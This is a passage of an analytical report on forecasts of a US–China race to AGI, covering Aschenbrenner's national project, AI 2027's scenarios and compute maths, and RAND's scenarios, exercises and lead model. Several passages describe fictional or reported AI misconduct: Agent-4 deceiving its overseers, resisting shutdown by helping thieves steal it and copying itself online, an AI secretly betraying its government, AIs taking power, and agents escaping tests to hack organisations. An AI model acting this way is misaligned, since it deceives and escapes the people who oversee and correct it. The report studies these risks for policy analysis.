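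They explain this by a research problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Discoveries increase the surface area, and once the main ones are made and mostly engineering remains, the field is on a "runway" and a state can sprint. Sprinting too early wastes money. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, when researchers had only a primitive idea of what AGI would involve.

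Nuclear physics was between these two stages in 1939. Physicists had discovered fission, but they had no agreed list of engineering tasks. Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the US began its full effort that December. Levin and Maas date the clear roadmap to 1942.

AI in 2020 was in a position something like that of physics in 1939. GPT-3 had shown that larger models became more capable, but nobody knew how far this would go. Levin and Maas thought the field was probably still approaching the runway. They proposed six signs that it had arrived:

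- **Defined sub-problems.** Researchers can name what models still do badly, but AGI remains a much vaguer goal than detonating a bomb.
- **A known return on resources.** Developers can predict how much better a model will get at predicting text if they add compute. They cannot say which jobs it will then be able to do.
- **Money in place of rare insight.** Developers can turn money into chips and experiments on a huge scale, though they still need new ideas.
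- **Parallel approaches.** Several companies run many experiments at once, so one failed idea does not halt the field.
- **Fast feedback.** A computer can quickly check code or a mathematical proof. Testing whether an AI can manage a business takes much longer.
- **Behaviour of key actors.** In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. OpenAI's compute budget alone is now about $50 billion.

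Money, parallel work and investors' behaviour suggest that building transformative AI is now mostly an engineering problem, although the vague goal and uncertain returns suggest that some discovery remains. On balance, AI today is closer to nuclear physics in 1942 than in 1939, but it has no equivalent of a finished bomb design.

This supports Aschenbrenner's forecast less than it seems to. Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could afford. Ten times OpenAI's compute budget is $500 billion a year, which as a share of GDP is about four times the Manhattan Project's peak. A hundred times is $5 trillion, or about 40 times that peak. Private companies are already sprinting, and a government that wanted to multiply their effort would have to spend far more than it did on the bomb. AI also has millions of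 paying customers, whereas only governments would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1941.

Levin and Maas also feared that states would change their behaviour suddenly. A government that believed it could sprint to AGI would assume that its rivals could too, and might start at once. Beijing's refusal of most of the Nvidia chips on offer suggests that, by late 2026, it had not concluded that such a sprint was possible.

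### How the dated predictions have fared

| Prediction | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Came true |
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Came true for the industry if chip sales count |
| Alarming demonstrations, such as AI hacking on its own | Before the project | Came true in summer 2026 |
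| Washington becomes frightened and debates an AGI project | 2026–27 | Partly true |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Well advanced at AI companies, not yet due |
| Developers train models on a $100 billion cluster | 2027–28 | Not yet |
| The project is under way, with researchers at a secure site | Late 2026–28 | Had not happened |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

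By December 2026, the leading companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028, so the forecast could still come true. But AI agents have already escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, which was one of the triggers he expected, and the US government did not respond by taking over the companies.

The US government has used narrower powers instead. The American Action Forum notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Government ownership was still only a possibility in August, as the title of the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) indicates. Aschenbrenner expected the investment boom to make the government take AI more seriously, but the boom has also given it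 less reason to fund its own project.

### Who would check the government

In Aschenbrenner's project, officials would decide when training starts and stops. He imagines them deciding whether to delay for three months when safety tests are ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Companies might still employ the researchers and own the chips, but the model would be kept at a guarded site under a national chain of command. The government would reserve military uses for itself and let companies develop civilian ones after the initial danger had passed.

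The Constitution and ordinary law would bind the project. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for the crisis he expects, so the government would largely write the safety rules for its own project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The Manhattan Project is a bad precedent for congressional oversight, since most of Congress and even the vice president did not know about it.

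Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the institutions that already restrain the armed forces: courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. These work partly because a leader needs many people's help to seize power. He warns that the head of a private AI company could stage a coup without its employees, because AI would have replaced most of them, but a president with the same AI might not need the generals either. His argument shows that private control would be dangerous without establishing that government control would be safe.

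Harris and Harris address this problem more directly, warning that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They propose that several people independently approve major decisions, and that overseers be able to question researchers without going through managers. Staff would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. Nobody could consult a highly persuasive model alone, and the project would need a way to halt if security, control of the AI or oversight failed.

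Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as a model, but they note that a nuclear officer has few choices beyond where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using a superintelligent AI could ask it for almost anything. They leave open how many people must approve a decision and who would test the overseers' loyalty. Secrecy makes both questions harder, because every additional overseer is another person who might leak.

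Both works assume that China is close behind and willing to steal. Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with Beijing seriously, but in November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to at least some joint guardrails. The assumption also matters for oversight, because officials who think they have only months will treat each extra approval as a dangerous delay. Harris and Harris want the checks in place before the project needs them, so Congress would have to design them before the emergency that Aschenbrenner expects will persuade it to act.

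## AI 2027: a leading US company against a centralised Chinese effort

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building AGI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a private company builds it while the White House gains increasing say over the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with four co-authors. In both of its endings, an American company builds superintelligence before China does, mainly because it has more compute. By December 2026, the scenario's compute forecast had held up well, but China had not merged its AI companies and no American company had a clear lead over the others.

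### The race up to October 2027

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026.

At that point China's leader starts to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the country's best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and share their data, methods and chips. More than 80 per cent of China's new chips go to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI compute.

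In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 by January 2027 and keeps it for its own research. A month later, Chinese spies use an insider's access to steal it, copying it in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. DeepCent then has its rival's best model but lacks the compute to improve it as quickly as OpenBrain can.

The White House adds new controls as its alarm grows:

- **February 2027:** The president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, because advisers from the tech industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team.
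- **May:** OpenBrain's defence contract requires security clearances for everyone working on its models. Some foreigners and supporters of AI safety lose their jobs.
- **August:** The government wiretaps employees. It also plans how it could use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres.
- **October:** A whistleblower reveals that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to help manage OpenBrain. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

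This is soft nationalisation, and most of it happens after AI has taken over OpenBrain's coding. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says major government intervention is unlikely before a company automates research engineering. Events have not contradicted this so far.

In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, all US companies together have 70 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. China has only a seventh as much compute as the US, but DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain because China pools its chips and the American companies do not.

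### The compute forecast

The compute supplement to AI 2027, by co-author Romeo Dean, combines two growth rates. The world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, as chips improve and factories make more of them, and the leading company's share of that stock grows by a factor of 1.5 each year.

*growth in the leading company's compute = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year*

Over the three years from December 2024 to December 2027, this gives an increase of 3.375³ ≈ 38, or roughly 40 times. Growth in the world's stock contributes a factor of about 11 (2.25³), and the company's larger share contributes the remaining factor of 3.4 (1.5³).

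Dean estimates that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The table multiplies that number by 3.375 each year and compares it with Dean's forecast of the world's stock.

| End of year | World (million H100-equivalents) | Leading company (million) | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 2025 | 18 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 2026 | 40 | 5.2 | 13% |
| 2027 | 100 | 17.7 | 18% |

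The first year turned out close to the forecast. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI and about 20 million sold worldwide. Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, about a fifth less than OpenAI has committed. The forecast of how a company will divide its chips between research, training and customers is much less certain, and Dean calls it a best guess.

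### How a compute deficit becomes a lag

The scenario uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up research. A company with a multiplier of 10 makes as much progress in algorithms in one month as it would ordinarily make in ten.

Suppose two developers start level, as they might after a theft, but one has half the compute and can do research only half as fast. After six months it has done what the leader did in the first three, so it is three months behind. In general:

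*lag = time since they were level × (1 − follower's speed ÷ leader's speed)*

If AI then makes both developers ten times faster, the lag after six months is still three months. But those three months now contain 30 months of ordinary progress, so the difference in ability is much larger.

The scenario's figures roughly fit this formula. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace and is two months behind, a little closer than the formula predicts, partly because a remaining spy has passed on research secrets. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain reached in June, and OpenBrain's is now 25. At those speeds DeepCent needs a month to do what OpenBrain does in 12 days, so it falls another 18 days behind each month.

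The multiplier overstates the acceleration in overall progress because it applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to more compute, which AI does not speed up in the short run. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times faster.

The assumption that half the compute means half the speed is also questionable. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute by early 2028, but after replacing its most capable design with a safer one, its multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150. Even in AI 2027's own scenario, a difference in design can cancel out much of a compute advantage.

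### The authors' case for an American win

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* bases its argument on chips. It estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. It expects this five-to-one ratio to last through 2027 because Taiwan makes the best chips with equipment from the US and its allies, and export controls limit what China can buy.

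Other estimates give the US a larger compute advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, later argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the US had ten times China's compute and was pulling further ahead. With a tenfold national advantage, OpenBrain would have nearly three times the compute of a fully centralised China if it kept its two-sevenths of the American total.

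AI 2027 nonetheless forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind, for two reasons. Centralisation lets China put about 10 per cent of the world's compute into one project, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. Research secrets also leak, because companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and learn from using each other's models.

Events support the second reason better than the first. China has not centralised, so by AI 2027's reasoning its best developer should be further behind than in the scenario. Yet the Asia Society estimates the gap between released models at only two to three months. Distillation is probably part of the reason. Chinese developers could not distil a model that its owner kept private, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

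AI 2027 also suggests that China's larger supply of scientists would not make up for its lack of chips. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster, because they would not have enough compute to test their ideas. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in researchers would therefore "barely" register.

AI 2027 understates the value of talent. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same figures imply that four times as many researchers would nearly double it (4^0.47 ≈ 1.9). That would offset a large part of OpenBrain's lead in compute. The paper's argument is stronger once AI does most of the research, because the number of researchers then also depends on chips.

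AI 2027 says that enforcing chip controls is the most important step for anyone who wants the US to win, and that a few hundred million dollars could decide the race. It favours the two countries ending the race and agreeing on how to develop AI safely.

### Who decides in the two endings

The story splits in October 2027, when the people in charge of OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence that it is deceiving them is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind. The AI Futures Project adds that the executives and defence officials making this decision would lose power by slowing down.

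In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. The AI does well in tests and uses the threat from China to argue for its own wider use. The government deploys it throughout the armed forces and relies on it for policy advice. Officials still have formal authority, but the AI has so much influence over them that they are very unlikely to shut it down. Once it has enough robots to run the economy, it kills all humans with a biological weapon.

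In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company returns to a design that reasons in readable English. Its new model has a multiplier of only 20, against Agent-4's 70, and DeepCent catches up.

To restore the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The companies agree not to resist this drastic use of the law in return for a place in the project. If even one went to court, the merger might take longer than the few weeks it takes in the scenario.

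The enlarged committee has 10 to 20 members, about half tech executives and half government officials, including the president. Every member must approve changes to the AI's rules of behaviour, and each can read the others' conversations with it. This makes it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but gives Congress and the public no control.

In AI 2027, the US and China fail to reach a deal in December 2027, but their AIs negotiate one the following July. DeepCent's AI secretly betrays China in exchange for resources in space, and the two AIs design a third to enforce the agreement. The scenario leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power to elected institutions or keeps it permanently.

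| Question | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts and stops training? | Executives and officials at first, then in practice the AI | The Oversight Committee |
| Who holds the model? | OpenBrain and the government on paper, but the AI escapes their control | OpenBrain, under the committee |
| Who can veto its use? | Officials, who no longer want to | The committee, but not Congress |
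| Which rules bind the builder? | A defence contract and the company's own rules for its AI | The committee's rules, and later a treaty that AI enforces |
| What do the authors assume about rivals? | China is two months behind and has already stolen a model | The same, but China catches up and its AI later betrays it |

The authors recommend neither ending, and the two do not deserve equal weight as forecasts. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. The AI Futures Project explains that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they wanted it to turn out well from a difficult start.

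### Whether one company will pull ahead

In an exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that both of AI 2027's endings have only one or two important AI models, whereas in reality companies keep overtaking one another. The reader thought many competing systems were more likely than a single winner. One of the authors replied that large training runs and data centres bring strong returns to scale, and that these will grow once AI speeds up research, so small developers would find it very hard to compete.

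The reply explains why small companies would drop out, but not why one giant would beat the others. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 OpenAI will have 20 per cent of the world's compute, Google's AGI effort 16, xAI 12 and Anthropic 11. If speed depended only on compute, Google would work at 80 per cent of OpenAI's pace and fall just 2.4 months behind in a year. With a high multiplier, those months could still matter greatly, but a better idea or a stolen model could reverse the order.

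The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) addresses the objection by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind it. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals a model. This is a more realistic starting point, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also close together in late 2026.

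OpenBrain, the early leader, loses the race. Competition pushes the companies to release powerful models sooner, and one of NeuroMorph's models causes four deaths in a hospital. Congress then requires companies to submit their models to the Energy Department for security tests. NeuroMorph merges with Elaris, partly because both distrust OpenBrain's safety work. When tests suggest that Elaris has the safer model, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

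The US therefore still ends up with one main project, but by presidential order. Such an order also causes OpenBrain's jump from 20 to 50 per cent in the slowdown ending. In both stories the final concentration depends on a political decision to merge the companies, because returns to scale alone would not merge them.

Other countries have more influence than in the original scenario. Agent-4 resists shutdown by helping Chinese hackers steal it, which briefly puts China ahead. It later spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including India and Brazil.

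Washington responds by setting aside 15 per cent of American AI compute for countries that allow inspections of their data centres. Its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, get votes on the Oversight Committee on steps that might give the US a decisive military advantage, but not on most daily decisions.

The AIs eventually bargain over the future and design another AI to enforce the deal, much as in the slowdown ending. The main author was surprised by the similarity and unsure whether it reflected reality or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but agreed that it corrected a flaw in the original, where Agent-4 does nothing to resist being shut down.

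### Later timelines and what they change

The title of AI 2027 suggests more confidence in the date than its authors had. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In the original text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, each author's most likely single year is 2027 or 2028. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a superhuman coder a 50% chance of existing, ranged from 2028 to 2030.

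In July 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast about a year and a half later, though it still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In early 2026 it again described 2027 as a leading possibility rather than its median for superhuman AI. It said that many events in the competing-AIs scenario would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves after it automates research than on when that automation begins.

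However, who builds it first depends heavily on the date. *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be in a strong position if the rapid phase began in the 2030s. By then China might make large numbers of advanced chips, and it can expand its electricity supply more easily than the US. The paper expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if export controls are weak, but thinks it could last beyond 2035 if they are strict. Each year's delay therefore makes the prediction of an American win depend more on how well Washington enforces its chip controls.

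Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted the US and China to avoid the race by agreeing on a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing superintelligence gradually. Co-author Thomas Larsen said this could spread the work over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

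## RAND's scenarios, exercises and model of a lasting lead

AI 2027 follows one chain of events to two endings. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation best known for national security work, has studied the same race with eight short scenarios, a series of role-playing exercises and an economic model. In the exercises, players gave different advice depending on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. The model suggests that a lead lasts only if it is self-reinforcing, and that the length of the head start has little effect on whether it lasts.

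### How RAND arrived at eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the weak points in a plan. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which could fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would give early warning of a failure. Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, wrote scenarios on that basis, and then set out what else would have to be true for each one to happen.

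RAND discussed early outlines of its scenarios with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and then revised them. The interviewees repeatedly raised centralisation, the degree to which one actor rather than many develops the most advanced AI. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, though some feared what a few powerful owners might do to democracy. The interviewees also disliked the idea that the US would simply win or lose. The final scenarios therefore vary in how centralised development is and in who gains power from it.

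| Future | Developers | Who gains | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Many | The US | Allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals chips and data |
| Cold War 2 | Many | US adversaries | China draws level with the US, and both arm themselves with AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Many | Neither | Companies, criminals and small states all obtain AGI |
| The Corked Bottle | Many | Development halts | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade |
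| The New '90s | One | The US | The US government controls AGI and decides who may use it |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | US adversaries | AGI strengthens China's system and strains democracies |
| The AGI Coup | One | Neither | AGI systems work together to take power from people |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Development halts | China fears falling behind for good and risks war, perhaps over Taiwan |

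The labels are imprecise. "One" developer can mean several American companies working with their government, or the handful of companies in The AGI Coup. In The Corked Bottle, the treaty slows development but doesn't stop it, because the US and China both keep funding AGI.

Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for the size of their impact, not their likelihood, and they give no probabilities. They included unlikely disasters because even a small chance of one can justify preparing for it. The fact that a single actor leads in four of the eight futures therefore does not mean that centralisation is as likely as not. The interviewees were mostly AI experts, so the scenarios may give too much weight to technical causes.

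### What makes development more or less centralised

The cost of compute has the most direct effect on how many developers can try to build AGI. If training it takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, only a few companies and governments can attempt it. Export controls also reduce the number of places where anyone can assemble a large cluster. Rules about who may do AI research, or public funding for one or two developers, would also reduce the number of competitors.

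Cheaper training widens the group of developers that can build AGI. If the first AGI costs $10 billion to train and better algorithms cut the cost threefold each year, a follower could train one two years later for $1.1 billion, which many large companies could afford. If the cost falls sixtyfold each year, the follower would need less than $3 million. The first builder may still be one of the few that could afford $10 billion, so development can begin centralised and then spread.

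A finished model is also easy to copy. If its owner publishes it or someone steals it, people who could never have trained AGI themselves can get it. Open publication of research helps everyone, but a formal coalition that pools its research may concentrate development in one project.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not independent. Rivalry between the US and China leads to export controls, which centralise development and may thereby give one side the advantage that the other feared. Cheap training, by contrast, makes it hard for any single country to dominate. Some combinations are therefore more plausible than others.

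### A coalition of democracies

In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, Japan and China all build AGI. The US and its allies gain most because they put it to use faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips, data and other inputs.

A lasting lead requires money from both investors and governments, and immigration rules that attract skilled researchers. Private companies do most of the work, so AGI must earn enough to keep them investing. If it doesn't, the US government would have to pay for much more of the development. The US and its allies must also act together, because no single country controls the chip supply chain. Pavel and colleagues see Japan and South Korea's cooperation on chip controls as a model.

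Two further assumptions are that AGI helps defenders as much as attackers, because governments would otherwise not let it spread so freely, and that developers can make it do what they intend. Pavel and colleagues are also unsure whether technical leadership brings a lasting advantage, since a country close behind might get most of the benefits.

The political assumptions look weak in late 2026. In the scenario, European and American regulators agree on a single approach to AGI, but the European Commission may soon open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The US has also restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models and wavered over selling chips to China. The funding assumption is the strongest, because private companies are investing more than the scenario requires.

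### The New '90s

The New '90s scenario is named after the decade after the Cold War, when the US had no serious rival. In it, American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides against wide release. This comes close to a government-led project, although companies still do the work.

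The government and companies jointly fund a large expansion of chip production and data centres to supply the compute. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues suggest this could be because export controls stop China from accumulating enough compute, strict security prevents theft, or nobody abroad finds a method that needs fewer chips. They also assume that the US depends much less on other countries than in the coalition scenario, and that the government and companies find ways to limit the social disruption.

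The AI break-ins of 2026 support the assumption about attackers, but the US government cannot control who uses Zhipu's open-weight model. The scenario also requires a US lead of a year or more, and the Asia Society estimates that Chinese models trail by only two to three months, so the lead is far too short unless American companies have much stronger models in private. Self-reliance is even further off, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. The US would therefore need a much larger lead before this future could happen, and the partnership alone would not create one.

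### Authoritarian Advantage

In the third future, AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy. China spreads AGI through its economy and sells surveillance systems, infrastructure and access to compute to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Robots replace low-skilled workers. Meanwhile, the US struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. It brings manufacturing home to avoid depending on China, but this raises costs and strains relations with its allies.

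The scenario gives China a lead in the commercial use of AGI but contains little about how China builds it, or whether it does so first. Pavel and colleagues mention investment in industrial robots but give no figure for training compute, and they don't explain how China gets enough chips to share them abroad while American controls restrict its supply. The state's relationship with industry is also vague. The state appears to direct how companies use AGI, which goes further than China's present mix of planning and competition among private firms.

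Most of the argument concerns government. Subordinates often tell a dictator what he wants to hear, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that a loyal and truthful AGI could solve this. It could also help officials plan the economy and identify dissidents. Democracies might adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy law, civil liberties and public consultation.

A regime may have trouble getting loyalty and truthfulness from the same system. An AI that repeats the official account of events to citizens might repeat it to the leader too, and one that reports failures candidly could embarrass the officials who control it. Judging by the warning in *Qiushi*, the party does not seem to take loyalty for granted either. The scenario is more persuasive about adoption. Stokes also doubted that being first would be enough without wide use, and a builder whose own society resisted the technology would gain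 less from it.

### Who would decide in the three futures

| Question | Coalition of democracies | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts and stops training? | Companies and laboratories in several countries | The US government, working with companies | Unspecified, but presumably companies under state direction |
| Who holds the model? | Many developers, including Chinese ones with models of their own | American companies, under government control | Presumably Chinese companies and the state |
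| Who can veto its use? | American and European regulators, in their own markets | The US government, which also controls foreign access | Presumably the party leadership |
| Which rules bind the builder? | Joint transatlantic rules and limits on exports | Rules agreed by the government and companies, with no details | Few that protect individuals |
| What do the authors assume about rivals? | They build AGI but lack the inputs to exploit it fully | They are more than a year behind | Democracies are divided and slow to adopt AGI |

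Several answers are presumptions because Pavel and colleagues wrote about the balance of power between countries and said less about control within them. In The New '90s, for example, the government is supposed to find "governance arrangements" that keep AGI safe. They don't specify who could overrule the president or stop a training run the president wanted, so the scenario could include strong congressional oversight or none.

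### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND's exercises test how people might behave when they have to make such decisions quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked the US government for direct support. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president.

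The exercises in this series last two hours and have 10 to 16 players. RAND's Rich Girven describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Their backgrounds vary by scenario. Four runs of another scenario, about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). These groups know the subject, but they are not a sample of the people who would make the real decision.

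Players first had to judge whether either claim was true. China might not be able to finish in a year, and the American company might have chosen a definition of AGI that suited it. The definition affected how much time players thought they had. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to have an agreed way of working with the companies.

Players then gave different advice depending on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. According to Predd and colleagues, those who thought it would favoured aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players often recommended public investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving companies access to classified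 data.

Those most worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had the same intelligence reports but disagreed about what AGI would do for the country that had it, which they could not learn from the reports.

The Chinese programme in the exercise is less plausible than its budget suggests. If it spent 80 per cent of the $200 billion on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy about 5.3 million H100s. That is roughly four to five times as many restricted Nvidia chips, in H100-equivalents, as are estimated to have reached China despite export controls. The programme would have to get most of its compute from other sources, probably slower Chinese chips, and have it all working within a year. Players who believed the 12-month target may therefore have felt more hurried than they should have.

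Later RAND authors also disagree about racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the US to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI instead of trying to win. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that growing shared risks, such as loss of control or the spread of dangerous AI, could give both countries a reason to cooperate. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the race as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI.

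### How a lead could feed on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) restates the players' disagreement as a mathematical question. A leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its economic gains keep widening its lead, so that no policy open to the follower would let it catch up. The term does not mean that the leader can conquer or command the follower.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work it does in the economy) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy that run it). Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, also builds up and adds to income.

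The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are level, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the initial head start has faded, they change each year as follows:

*change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

*change in deployment gap = λ₂ × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − hardware penalty*

*change in hardware gap = λ₃ × hardware gap + μ × income gap*

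The three λ terms show what each gap does if left alone. They are usually negative, because followers copy, invest and catch up. With λ at −0.2, a gap halves in about three and a half years. The other terms work in the leader's favour:

- **Learning (β).** Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it.
- **Adoption (ρ).** Better AI is cheaper and more reliable, so businesses use more of it.
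- **Reinvestment (μ).** Higher income pays for more chips and data centres.

The hardware penalty applies when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its extra hardware can run. Only AI that is running counts towards learning. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the gap in deployed AI.

When hardware is plentiful, a lead closes if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and

*λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ*

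The left side measures how fast followers catch up, and the right side measures how strongly learning and adoption reinforce each other. If both λs are −0.2, the left side is their product, 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01 and the lead closes. If they are both 0.3, the right side is 0.09 and the lead grows.

A positive λ₁ means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. Since λ₂ is negative in every run, the left side of the condition for closing the gap is then negative, and the condition cannot hold.

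If hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI the leader can deploy, but the leader can use its extra income to buy more. With λ₁ negative, the lead grows when

*β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)*

A chip shortage can protect the leader as well as restrain it, because the follower has less money to overcome the same shortage. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the growth of the income gap but does not close a self-reinforcing technology gap.

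### One path, worked through

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, the follower catches up quickly and there is no intelligence explosion. All three λs are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, and μ is 0.1. If a six-month head start gives the leader log gaps of 0.25 in technology and 0.25 in hardware, it is 28 per cent ahead in each. With hardware limiting deployment, its income is 65 per cent higher than the follower's.

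At first the technology gap grows at a rate of (−0.2 × 0.25) + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.175 a year. The hardware gap does not change, because the follower's catch-up cancels out the leader's reinvestment: (−0.2 × 0.25) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0. But the leader's better technology soon raises its income, which pays for more hardware, and then both gaps grow.

The table compares this path with a "stable gap" case that starts from the same point. In that case, the follower catches up a little more slowly (λ = −0.15), but the leader learns much less from deployment (β = 0.2) and reinvests half as much (μ = 0.05). Both columns simplify Sytsma's version by ending the head start all at once.

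| Years after the head start | Leader's income relative to follower's, flywheel | Leader's income relative to follower's, stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| 5 | 4.1 times | 1.61 times |
| 10 | 22 times | 1.55 times |
| 20 | Over a million times | 1.43 times |

The last figure for the flywheel is not credible as a forecast, because nothing in these equations slows the growth of a gap, whereas a real leader would run short of workers, materials or customers. Sytsma notes that the gap would level off at some very large size if catching up became easier as the gap widened. The equations are more useful for telling whether a lead will grow than for predicting its size.

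### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly and averaged only about 30 per cent.

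A longer head start hardly changed the share of leads that closed. It mainly made growing leads larger. About 42 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap with a three-month head start, compared with about 60 per cent with a 24-month head start.

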